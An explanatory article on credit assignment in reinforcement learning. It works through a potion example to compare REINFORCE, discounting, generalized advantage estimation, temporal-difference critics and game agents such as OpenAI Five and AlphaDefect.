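# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning when reward depends on earlier choices

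## Rewards that depend on earlier choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. Researchers train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way. Often the only reward is an outcome reward, given at the end of the episode for a win or a correct answer, and the action that led to it may have come many steps earlier. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each past action contributed to an outcome.

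### The potion example

Suppose an agent has a potion before a fight and drinks it with probability 0.5. It then makes, say, 100 decisions during the fight. Its only reward comes at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent wins with probability 0.6 if it drank the potion and 0.4 if it didn't.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Here the policy gives 0.5 to drinking and 0.5 to skipping. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

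G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so it matters a good deal for early choices. With γ = 0.99, a win a hundred steps after the potion adds only 0.37 to the return from the step when the agent drinks it. The potion example uses no discount (γ = 1), so the return from any step is 1 in a won episode and 0 in a lost one.

The value function v(s) gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Before the fight, the value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so drinking has an advantage of +0.1 and skipping has an advantage of −0.1.

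The agent starts without any of these numbers and has to estimate them from episodes that end with a reward of 1 or 0. Alongside the policy, many algorithms train a second function, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic's estimates hold only for the current policy, because the value of an early action depends on what the agent does later. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that picking up a key has little value if the policy never leads to the door.

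### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, named the credit assignment problem. In 1961 he considered programs that play chess or checkers. Winning is a clear test of success for such a program, but each win results from "a vast number of internal decisions", and Minsky asked how to divide the credit among them. Dividing it equally works only when the decisions are largely independent. For harder problems, he favored rewarding subgoals along the way, an idea that many current methods still use.

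Pignatelli and colleagues recast credit assignment as the problem of estimating an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a small environment in which the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the goal. After the right first move, every later action is optimal because none can prevent the agent from reaching the goal. A list of optimal actions would therefore include all the later ones, even though they contributed nothing. The advantage handles this case well because it is zero wherever the choice of action makes no difference. But it is only one of nine measures of influence tabulated in their survey, and they leave open which of them should be called credit.

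Credit is hard to assign partly because it is always relative to an alternative. Drinking the potion adds 0.2 to the chance of winning compared with skipping it, and 0.1 compared with the policy's usual mixture of drinking and skipping. The second number is the advantage. Both numbers are correct, so Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proposes that researchers state the comparison action whenever they make a claim about credit.

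### Delay, sparsity, noise and exploration

An agent may fail to learn the right early choice for several reasons, which writers often treat as one. Small changes to the potion example show how they differ.

Delay is a problem even when luck plays no part. If drinking the potion always led to a win and skipping it always led to a loss, the agent would still wait a hundred steps for any sign that the two actions differ. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measure this delay by the credit assignment length, which is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more expected reward than the alternatives. In the potion game, it equals the full length of the episode. It is also the number of updates a simple learning rule needs to link a win to the potion, if each update passes information back by one step. Many algorithms also give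 more credit to actions close to the reward, but it is easy to build a task where this rule of thumb fails. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) includes one in which the first decision is both the most relevant and the most remote in time.

Sparse reward differs from delayed reward, although Pignatelli and colleagues observe that the literature often confuses the two. With delayed reward, actions may change the outcome in nearly every episode, but the effect appears late, whereas with sparse reward the outcome hardly ever varies. Suppose the enemy is so strong that the agent wins with probability 0.006 after drinking the potion and 0.004 after skipping it. The potion still raises the probability of winning by half, but 199 fights in 200 end in zero reward, and the agent learns almost nothing from them. The original potion game is sparse only in the weak sense that a single step carries the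 reward, since half of its episodes end in a win.

The original game does have outcome noise. In a hundred typical episodes, the agent drinks fifty times and wins thirty of those fights, and it skips fifty times and wins twenty. The result is therefore misleading in forty episodes, when the agent loses after drinking or wins after skipping. The result of one fight gives about 0.03 bits of information about whether the agent drank. This would be equally true if the fight ended one step after the potion. Only more episodes or a learning signal with less variance will help.

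The last difficulty is exploration. If the policy almost never drinks, the agent has no record of what drinking does, and credit assignment can't make up for the missing data. An extreme case is Deep Sea, a task from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a collection of small diagnostic tests. The agent descends a grid of N rows and finds the reward only if it moves right at every row, so random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ. At fifty rows, that is about one chance in 10¹⁵. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, exploration has to produce the first successes before credit assignment can learn from them. They consider it an open question how many successes a credit assignment method needs before it can start to improve the policy. The potion agent doesn't have an exploration problem because it drinks in half of its episodes.

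Osband and colleagues test these abilities separately. For noise, they rerun basic tasks with random disturbances of increasing size added to the reward. For credit assignment, they use an umbrella problem. As *Policy Gradients Incorporating the Future* (2021) describes it, the agent sees a forecast of rain or shine, decides whether to take an umbrella, and then passes through a long stretch of random, unrelated events. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if the choice suited the forecast. Only the first decision affects the reward, and the unrelated events can last a hundred steps.

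### Visible and hidden effects

The problem changes considerably depending on whether the agent can see the effect of its early choice. Suppose first that the fight screen shows a mark beside the agent for as long as the potion works. The current state then contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. This setting is a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action, even when a much earlier choice led to that state. An accurate critic would value the start of the fight at 0.6 with the mark and 0.4 without it, so its estimates would reflect the benefit of drinking one step after the potion, long before the reward. The delay still makes such a critic difficult to learn. Ni and colleagues note that a Markov decision process never requires memory beyond the current state, but its credit assignment length can be as long as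 the episode.

The umbrella is a visible case because the agent carries it in plain view all day. The lasting "power" cards in the deck-building game Slay the Spire 2 are also visible. According to *Slay the Spire 2* (2026), an explainer by a developer training an agent on the game, a power card played on turn 1 helps over the next eight turns, while an attack helps on the turn the agent plays it.

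Without the mark, two fights that look identical on screen have different odds, and a critic that receives only the screen will learn a value near 0.5 for the opening of both. The environment is then partially observable, and the chance of reward, given what the agent can see, depends on history. This can happen because an earlier choice has a hidden effect, as with the unmarked potion, or because the reward rule itself refers to past events. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet been served. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already objected in the 1990s, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, that the usual assumption that rewards depend only on the current state is often inappropriate.

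An agent in this position needs memory, though the policy and the critic may need different amounts of it. In a common test called Key-to-Door, the agent picks up a key, spends a long middle phase collecting apples, and then walks to a door that gives a reward only if the agent has the key. Ni and colleagues estimate that the best policy for this task needs little memory, since the agent should walk to the door whether or not it has the key, but the final reward depends on whether it picked up the key at the start. The same is true of the unmarked potion if it changes the odds of winning the fight without changing the best moves. The policy then doesn't need to remember the potion, but the critic does, or its estimates will be wrong.

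One solution is to add the missing information about earlier choices to the state. A reward machine is a small automaton that runs beside the environment and records which milestones the agent has passed. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that finds equipment, then platinum or gold, and receives its reward only on reaching the marketplace. The same last step can earn different rewards after different histories, but once the machine's record is part of the state, the reward is Markovian again and standard algorithms apply. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that these machines cannot express some rewards, for example those that depend on counting how many times the agent has reached a state. They also don't shorten the delay, since the agent still receives its reward only at the marketplace.

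Ni and colleagues showed by experiment that memory and credit assignment are separate abilities. They used a corridor that ends in a junction, with a sign that tells the agent which way to turn. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign and receives a small penalty immediately after any wrong step in the corridor, so the task tests memory alone. In the active version, the sign is one step behind the start, and the agent must first learn to go back and read it, a choice that is rewarded only at the end. Agents built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, solved the passive version at lengths up to 1,500 steps but failed the active one at 250. These were small networks from 2023, so the figures are of historical interest, but the contrast shows that the agents could remember the sign and did not learn to go back and read it.

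Language-model agents face both problems at once, because what they remember often results from an earlier choice. In *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, Shen and Li (2026) studied agents that play text-based cooking games using a short note. At every step, one model, the writer, rewrites the note and discards the history; another, the reader, acts from the note and the current observation alone. Shen and Li inserted walks of up to forty steps between reading the recipe and starting to cook. Agents given a note of 128 tokens (word fragments) that held the right facts won nearly every game. With notes from writers guided only by a prompt, they won at most 17%. Training the writer raised the win rate by 7 percentage points when the agent needed the facts soon, but in held-out games it brought no significant gain at longer delays. Shen and Li attribute this limit to credit assignment.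 Keeping the knife's location in the note at step 5 helps only if every later rewrite keeps it too, and a score for a single rewrite does not capture that. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same obstacle on a larger scale, where the value of storing something may not show until a hundred or more steps later, and where it is hard to tell whether memory or reasoning was at fault when the agent then fails.

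Hidden information can make an action's effect impossible to determine, not just harder to estimate. Zhang gives a construction that also applies to the potion. Suppose a hidden property of the enemy determines whether the agent drinks, and the agent wins every time. The agent might have lost some of those fights without the potion, or the potion might have made it lose the fights in which it didn't drink. The records are the same in both cases, so no amount of this kind of data can show whether the potion helps or harms. The agent in the running example avoids this problem because it drinks at random, whatever enemy it faces.

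### Where the remedies act

Researchers have tried to fix this process in three ways. Some keep the outcome reward and improve the critic, so that the value estimate changes soon after the early choice; *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that credit assignment then depends entirely on the critic. Others change the reward, either by adding designed rewards for useful early steps, which can divert the agent from the original task if overdone, or by learning to redistribute the final reward to the steps that contributed to it. A third approach estimates each action's contribution directly, either by measuring how much more likely the action is once the outcome is known or by rerunning the episode from the same point with a different choice.

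## Why policy gradients are slow to credit early choices

Policy gradient methods make actions more or less likely in proportion to an estimate of their advantage or return. The simplest one, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), weights each action by the return that followed it. These updates are right on average, but each return also reflects everything else that happened in the episode, so the small effect of an early action takes many episodes to detect.

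### The REINFORCE update

Suppose the policy depends on adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Training should raise the expected return J, which is the sum over all possible episodes τ of the episode's probability times its return:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

The agent can't compute the slope of this sum directly, because it doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions. REINFORCE relies on an identity from calculus, ∇P = P ∇log P, which turns the slope into an average over episodes that the agent can sample:

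∇J = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states. Its logarithm is a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. The environment's terms have zero slope and drop out:

∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) G(τ)]

The gradient ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction to move θ to make action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. After each episode, REINFORCE moves θ in this direction for every action the agent took, by an amount proportional to the return.

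It is possible to remove some of the noise without changing the average. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own choices is zero. Multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on the chosen action still gives zero on average. The update can therefore ignore rewards that came before the action, which leaves the return Gₜ from step t onward. For the same reason, it can subtract a baseline b(sₜ), a quantity that cuts the variance of the update without changing the expected gradient:

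∇J = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) (Gₜ − b(sₜ))]

Most of the noise remains, however. The only reward in the potion game comes at the end, so Gₜ is the same for the potion and for all hundred decisions in the fight. With a baseline of 0.5, a win makes all 101 actions more likely, including the mistakes, and a loss makes all of them less likely. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) write in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the variance grows with the length of the task because the effect of one action is mixed with those of past and future actions. In a neural network, the same weights usually produce all these choices, so noise from the fight also disturbs what the agent learns about the potion.

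### How many episodes the potion needs

In the potion example, suppose a single number θ sets the probability of drinking through the logistic function, so that θ = 0 gives 0.5. At θ = 0, the term ∇log π is +0.5 if the agent drinks and −0.5 if it skips. The other factor, the return minus a baseline of 0.5 (the expected return), is +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss.

Each episode therefore produces a gradient of +0.25 when the agent drinks and wins or skips and loses, which happens in 60 episodes out of 100, and −0.25 in the other 40. The mean is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 − 0.0025), or about 0.245.

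The noise in one episode is thus about five times the signal. Averaging over n episodes divides the noise by √n. A common threshold for telling an effect from chance is two standard errors. The mean reaches it when 0.05 = 2 × 0.245/√n, or after about 96 episodes. Without the baseline, it takes 196.

The figure of 96 episodes assumes that the potion has a large effect. If the potion raises the win probability only from 0.49 to 0.51, the mean gradient falls to 0.005 while the standard deviation stays near 0.25. The agent then needs about 10,000 episodes, roughly a hundred times as many for an effect one tenth as large.

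Unrelated rewards can be just as damaging. Suppose the agent in the original potion example also collects random rewards at 50 steps of the fight, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1. They add 50 to the variance of the return and 12.5 to the variance of the gradient, so the gradient's standard deviation rises from 0.245 to about 3.5. The agent now needs about 20,000 episodes. These calculations don't depend on the length of the delay. A long delay hurts REINFORCE mainly because it leaves more time for unrelated events to add variance to the return.

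Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) derived a general version of this result in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. They divide the squared length of the expected gradient by the variance of its estimate, and show that variance in any unrelated reward between the choice and its payoff lowers this ratio. Larger batches of episodes raise the ratio only in proportion to their size. In their Key-to-Door experiments, undiscounted agents with an ordinary recurrent network learned to pick up the key when the reward from the apples varied little, and did steadily worse as it varied more. In a harder task, the agent had to look for a colored square at the start and choose the matching one after 30 seconds of collecting apples. Agents with a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the square when the apples were worth nothing. When each apple was worth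 five points and the variance of the apple reward was 630, none of the standard agents learned to look for it.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the umbrella problem that is even closer to the potion example. Only the agent's choice at the first of 50 steps matters. The agent then receives −0.08 or +0.12 at random at each step, and at the end it receives 0.02 if the choice suited the forecast or −0.02 if it didn't. By the same arithmetic, REINFORCE with a good baseline would need about 5,000 episodes for each forecast to tell the right choice from the wrong one.

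### Discounting and generalized advantage estimation

One way to reduce the noise is to give less weight to rewards that come long after an action. The discount γ does this by making rewards fade over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Schulman and colleagues use γ to reduce noise when the goal is the undiscounted return.

The response function χ(l) is the change in expected reward l steps later when the agent takes a given action instead of following its policy's usual mixture. The discounted advantage of the action is the sum of γˡχ(l) over all later steps. Suppose drinking a potion affects reward only at the end of a fight, a hundred steps later, where χ equals 0.1. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the advantage of drinking it from 0.1 to 0.037.

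A smaller advantage with the right sign still pushes the policy in the right direction, but discounting can also change which action is best. Suppose the agent could sell the potion for an immediate reward of 0.1. It should keep the potion, because drinking it is worth 0.2 more than going without. But discounting reduces that 0.2 to 0.073, so the agent learns to sell. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) concludes that lowering the discount isn't feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards. It adds that raising it causes other problems for agents that learn from another policy's data, chiefly errors that build up in the value estimates.

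Another way to reduce noise is bootstrapping, which means using the critic's estimate of a later state in place of the rewards still to come. Writing V for the critic's estimate, the basic quantity is the critic's surprise at one step:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This surprise is already an estimate of the advantage of aₜ. If the new state is worth more than the critic predicted, the action was probably better than average. Adding the next surprise, multiplied by γ, cancels the intermediate value V(sₜ₊₁), so the new estimate uses two real rewards before relying on the critic. Adding all the surprises up to the end of the episode in this way gives Gₜ − V(sₜ), which is REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline.

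Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, takes a weighted average of all these estimates. The estimate with k real rewards gets the weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the average simplifies to

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first temporal-difference error, so it has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1, the critic's errors no longer bias the gradient, but the estimate has all the noise of the return. Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, whereas a λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate.

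The weights can become very small for an early choice. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a surprise 50 steps after the potion has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and a surprise 100 steps after it has a weight of about 0.006. Suppose the fight ends 100 steps after the potion and the critic gives a value of 0.5 throughout, so the only surprise is the final result. The average update for drinking is then about 170 times smaller than it should be, while the last decision of the fight receives a full-size update.

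The usual settings come from tasks in which this matters less. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, rewarding forward speed at every 0.01-second step, and found that λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. For a four-legged robot they used γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, so the weights fade over about 22 steps, or a fifth of a second. That may be long enough to judge a leg movement, but in the potion game 22 steps would cover only the first part of the fight.

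### How value travels back from the reward

GAE needs a critic, and the usual way to train one is temporal-difference learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with learning from full returns, which has to wait for the end of the episode. Temporal-difference learning can adjust the estimate after each step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the reward plus the value of the next state. Suppose the fight screen shows only the step number and the potion's mark, and every value starts at 0.5. When the agent wins its first fight, only the last state's value changes, because every other state leads to one whose value is still 0.5. The value of the state before it can change in the next fight with the same mark, and each later fight with that mark can extend the change one state further back toward the potion.

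*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this process to motivate a method that moves the final reward to earlier steps. The paper proves that if all values start at zero and the only reward r comes at the end, an action value k steps before the last one receives its first update no earlier than episode k, and that this update has size αᵏ⁺¹r. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, the update is one hundred-billionth of the reward. Eligibility traces avoid the delay by passing each prediction error directly to earlier states, but they multiply the update by (γλ)ᵏ.

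Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially many updates to correct its bias, but their proof covers only the size of the first update, and later updates add to it. If the agent passes through the same sequence of states every time, a value k steps back gets halfway to its final level after about k/α episodes. For the potion, with α = 0.1, this means about 1,000 fights with the mark and 1,000 without. That is far fewer than an exponential number, but about twenty times the 96 episodes that REINFORCE needs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues have in mind the less favorable case in which the agent takes varied routes and visits each state only occasionally. An agent that stores and replays its episodes can repeat the updates without more fights.

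Learning from full returns has no such lag, since every state in the episode receives the final result at once. Its weakness is variance. With no discount, the variance of the return after an action is the sum of three parts:

- the variance of the immediate reward;
- the variance in the value of the next state and action;
- the average variance of the return from there on.

With full returns, randomness at a late step adds its full variance to the estimate for every earlier action that can lead to that step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of affected actions grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once they cover most of the states the agent can reach. Temporal-difference learning avoids this added variance because it replaces the rest of the episode with a fixed estimate.

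One experiment compared a temporal-difference method with eligibility traces to learning from full returns. In the task, the first action determines a bonus at the end, while random later events change the final reward by amounts that average to zero. With a delay of 10 steps, the temporal-difference method needed about 66,000 episodes and full returns about 11,000. With a delay of 40 steps, they needed about 467,000 and 57,000. Quadrupling the delay multiplied the number of episodes by about seven for temporal-difference learning and about five for full returns, a steep but far from exponential increase.

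Temporal-difference learning can also appear to have succeeded when its early value estimates are still wrong. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) considers a fixed chain of states and defines the residual at each step as the gap between the estimated value and the reward plus the next estimated value. The error in the value at the start is exactly the sum of the residuals along the chain. The training loss measures each residual separately, so it can be tiny even when their sum is large. In the potion game, residuals of 0.001 with the same sign at each of a hundred steps add up to an error of 0.1, as large as the advantage of drinking.

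*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports evidence of this problem in deep networks trained on stored data. One-step temporal-difference learning produced value estimates far from the true values, and it struggled with long tasks whatever the hyperparameters. Using several real rewards before each bootstrap means fewer errors accumulate. But *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* finds that when the data come from another policy, using longer stretches of real rewards adds more bias from that policy's actions.

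### What an exact critic would change

If its input shows whether the agent drank the potion, an exact critic assigns the start of the fight a value of 0.6 after drinking and 0.4 after skipping. The value before the choice is 0.5, so the first temporal-difference error is +0.1 for drinking and −0.1 for skipping, which is the true advantage of each choice.

The value at the start of the fight already includes the potion's effect, so all later surprises average to zero and the average GAE estimate for drinking is 0.1 at any λ. In Schulman and colleagues' terms, replacing the rewards with an exact critic's surprises turns a delayed response into an immediate one. Pignatelli and colleagues say more generally that values turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present.

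The choice of λ then affects only how much noise from the fight enters the estimate. The table gives the number of episodes needed to reach two standard errors with an exact critic, assuming that each of the 100 steps contributes equally to the uncertainty about who wins and that the unrelated rewards fall in the first 50.

| λ | Potion example | With unrelated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
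| 0.95 | about 9 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | about 96 | about 20,000 |

At λ = 0, the gradient from each episode is 0.5 × 0.1 after drinking and −0.5 × (−0.1) after skipping. Both equal 0.05, so a single episode is enough to estimate the gradient. The delay and the unrelated rewards no longer affect the estimate.

The difficulty now lies in learning the critic. To find that the fight is worth 0.6 with the mark and 0.4 without it, the agent has to compare the win rates of the two kinds of fight. If it plays half of its episodes each way, the difference of 0.2 reaches two standard errors after 96 episodes, the same number that REINFORCE needs. A critic that learns from full returns has no more evidence about the potion than REINFORCE does, but it retains that evidence, whereas REINFORCE discards each episode after one update. This advantage is temporary, because the values change as the agent learns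 to fight better and the critic has to keep up with them.

The critic can do better than this if it also learns from other fights. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy, so estimating each version's sales directly would take an enormous number of visitors. Temporal-difference learning instead estimates the chance of a sale at the checkout from all the visitors who reach it, and multiplies this by each version's click rate. Pooling the data this way helps most when comparing two early choices. In a simulated chain of 120 steps with five possible states at each, it cut the mean squared error for single values about fivefold and the error for the difference between two starting states by up to a hundredfold. The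 error of the direct estimate of this difference grew in proportion to the length of the chain, while the temporal-difference error stayed the same.

This benefit depends on different choices leading to the same later states. In the potion game, if the potion only adds health, fights with and without it will pass through many of the same states, so each result helps to evaluate both choices. If the potion also leaves a mark on the screen for the whole fight, the two kinds of fight share no states after the choice, and their results can't be pooled. A more detailed state can therefore make the critic slower to learn. Leaving out a detail that affects the outcome is worse, because it makes the critic wrong. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point about the shop, where the pooled estimate is biased if the chance of a sale at the checkout depends on which page the visitor saw first.

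If the critic fits a batch of recent episodes so closely that every surprise is zero, the gradient is also zero and the policy learns nothing from that batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore compute each policy update before retraining the critic on the same batch.

### When the critic cannot see the potion

Without the mark, a critic whose only input is the screen assigns a value of 0.5 to the start of every fight, so the surprise after the choice is zero whether or not the agent drank. At λ = 0, drinking the potion therefore never receives credit, however many episodes the agent plays.

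With a larger λ, the choice to drink also gets some credit from later steps. The fights after drinking go better than the critic can predict from the screen alone, producing small positive surprises that total 0.1 on average. If these are spread evenly over the hundred steps, GAE with λ = 0.95 retains about a fifth of the total. If they all come at the end, it retains less than a hundredth. Only λ = 1 retains the full amount. The critic is then only a baseline, and a poor baseline adds noise but no bias, so the agent again needs about 96 episodes.

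This difference between settings can reveal that part of the state is hidden from the agent. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares the value estimates an agent learns with two settings of λ. One-step temporal-difference learning treats each observation as the full state, but averaging full returns does not. For drinking the unmarked potion, the one-step estimate is 0.5 and the average return is 0.6. Allen and colleagues prove that this difference is always zero in a Markov decision process and almost always nonzero in a broad class of partially observable ones.

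They also used the gap to train an agent's memory. The agent used a recurrent network to make two value estimates with different settings of λ, and training reduced the difference between them along with the usual losses. On a set of large partially observable tasks, this agent often did significantly better than a recurrent agent with a single value estimate, and never did worse.

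## Keeping the outcome reward and improving the value function

An exact critic would credit the potion one step after the agent drinks it. One remedy for slow credit is therefore to keep rewarding only results and make the critic accurate enough to pass credit back to earlier choices. The best argument for this is that the reward defines the task. An agent rewarded only for winning can raise its return only by winning, whereas a bonus for drinking potions depends on the designer's guess about how much they help. The critic's estimates are guesses too, but every finished episode provides evidence to correct them. A critic trained on many fights can also estimate the value of an early choice the agent has rarely made, if that choice leads to a position similar to ones in its training data.

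Two game-playing systems, OpenAI Five and AlphaDefect, show how well this approach can work. Both also received some reward for progress, so neither tests learning from the final outcome alone.

### OpenAI Five's long horizon

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the team battle game Dota 2 in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves roughly 20,000 decisions. OpenAI trained the agent using GAE at λ = 0.95 and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy.

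They expressed the discount as a horizon in game time:

H = T/(1 − γ)

Here T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. During training, Berner and colleagues raised H from 60 to 840 seconds, which raises γ from about 0.998 to 0.99984. In a separate experiment, they took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains diminished. They conclude that their method can assign credit over such spans.

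At λ = 0.95, the GAE weights fade over about 20 steps, which is less than three seconds of play, so an effect that appeared minutes after an action could influence the update almost solely through the critic's estimates.

The experiment is weaker evidence about single early choices. The agent also earned rewards for gold, experience, kills and damaged buildings, so a longer horizon may have helped it collect more of these without linking any one decision to the final win. Hand-written rules also controlled which items the agent bought, and buying items is the closest thing in Dota 2 to choosing a potion before a fight. In a small run with reward only for winning or losing, and a horizon of one hour, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but much more slowly than with the detailed rewards.

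### AlphaDefect's two credit chains

The game Slay the Spire 2 is closer to the potion example. The player fights with a deck of cards and adds to it between fights, over about 50 floors in three acts. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) trained a separate network for each of six characters. A run with one of them, the Defect, takes about 800 decisions, 85% of them in combat. A card picked on the second floor can affect every later fight.

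AlphaDefect uses PPO with no discount (γ = 1) and assigns credit on two timescales. For decisions inside fights, it uses ordinary GAE with λ = 0.95.

This would serve a card pick badly. If a fight of 60 decisions follows, its final result reaches the card pick with a weight of only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. AlphaDefect therefore builds a second chain from the non-combat decisions alone, such as card picks, purchases and choices of the next room. Let Rₖ be the sum of all rewards between non-combat decision k and the next one, including those from any fight in between, and let Vₖ be the critic's value at decision k. The surprise and the advantage are then:

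dₖ = Rₖ + Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ

Âₖ = dₖ + 0.95 Âₖ₊₁

This treats a run as a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions varies. A whole fight counts as one step, so the choice of room just before the fight receives the fight's result at full weight, and a card pick one decision earlier receives it multiplied once by 0.95.

The difference is large when the critic is inaccurate. Suppose the agent drinks the potion, chooses a room and fights for 60 decisions, and the critic has not learned that the potion helps. If the critic's only prediction error comes at the final result, ordinary GAE credits drinking with less than 0.005 on average, while the second chain credits it with 0.095, close to the true advantage of 0.1. With an exact critic, both would give 0.1 on average. The second chain corrects for errors in the critic, but its estimates vary more with luck in the fight. AlphaDefect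 also rescales the two groups of advantages separately, so that combat decisions, which are far more common, do not set the scale for card picks.

Even the second chain covers only a short part of a run, because the program sends each run to the learner in segments. A segment ends at the first choice of room after at least 64 decisions. Both chains stop there, and the critic's value replaces everything that follows. A segment may contain only one or two fights, so a card picked in the first act gets credit for the final boss fight only through the critic's estimate of what the new deck is worth.

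Segments also let the agent learn from early decisions before the run ends. At first, Chen and colleagues sent only complete runs, and about two thirds of the first-act decisions were too old to use when they arrived. The Defect's win rate on the same 1,000 seeds (fixed random starting conditions) rose from 12.6% shortly before they introduced segments to 29.4% shortly after. Some of that increase came from the roughly 2,300 training updates between the two tests.

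Relying on the critic also let its errors affect play directly. For two characters, AlphaDefect ended the combat chain at the first decision after the fight, where the critic's values were too low, so finishing a fight looked worse than prolonging it. Chen and colleagues moved the end of the chain to the next choice of room and subtracted the average remaining error.

### Progress rewards and practice fights

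AlphaDefect receives a reward of 0.02 for each floor, 0.1 or 0.5 for the first-act boss depending on the character, 0.5 for the second-act boss, 1.5 for the first of two final bosses and 4 for winning the run. A won run brings about 7, more than half of it at the end. The only other term is a penalty of 0.1 for discarding a potion without taking a new one. Apart from that penalty, the agent is rewarded only for results and has to learn which cards lead to them.

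The Defect's early training also included rewards for health, relics (items with permanent effects), upgrades and potion use. Chen and colleagues removed them, partly because replayed boss fights showed that these rewards overvalued upgrades and relics by factors of two to six. They also withheld the progress rewards until the agent won, but only for about the last 400 of the same run's 165,000 updates, so this can't show whether AlphaDefect would have learned from wins alone.

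For most characters, half of the game processes play full runs and half play practice fights. During full runs, the program saves the agent's deck, relics, potions and health at every choice of room. A practice fight usually starts from one of these saved states, with new random draws, so the agent can play the same fight with the same deck several times. This helps separate the deck's quality from luck. Practice fights have their own reward, mainly +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus the change in health. For the two final bosses, the program more often picks saved states where the critic predicts an uncertain outcome.

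Practice fights made no measurable difference late in training. Chen and colleagues continued one character's training from 0.60 to 0.74 billion decisions with and without them. The version without practice had a win rate 0.8 percentage points higher (95% interval −3.0 to +4.6). They didn't test whether practice helps earlier, when the agent rarely reaches the last bosses.

### A critic that sees hidden information

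The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agent won't have when it plays. Berner and colleagues note that giving the critic the full state of the game improved the training of AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaDefect's critic receives the order of the draw pile, the upcoming encounters and the next random enemy move, none of which the policy receives.

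Giving the critic hidden information lets it account for some of the luck in the outcome. Suppose the enemy in the potion example is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the agent can't tell which. Against a weak enemy, the agent wins with probability 0.9 after drinking and 0.7 after skipping. Against a strong one, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4. Before the choice, an ordinary critic predicts 0.5, while a critic given the enemy's strength predicts 0.8 or 0.2. With the second critic's prediction as the baseline, REINFORCE needs about 60 episodes to detect the potion's effect, compared with 96 for the ordinary critic's.

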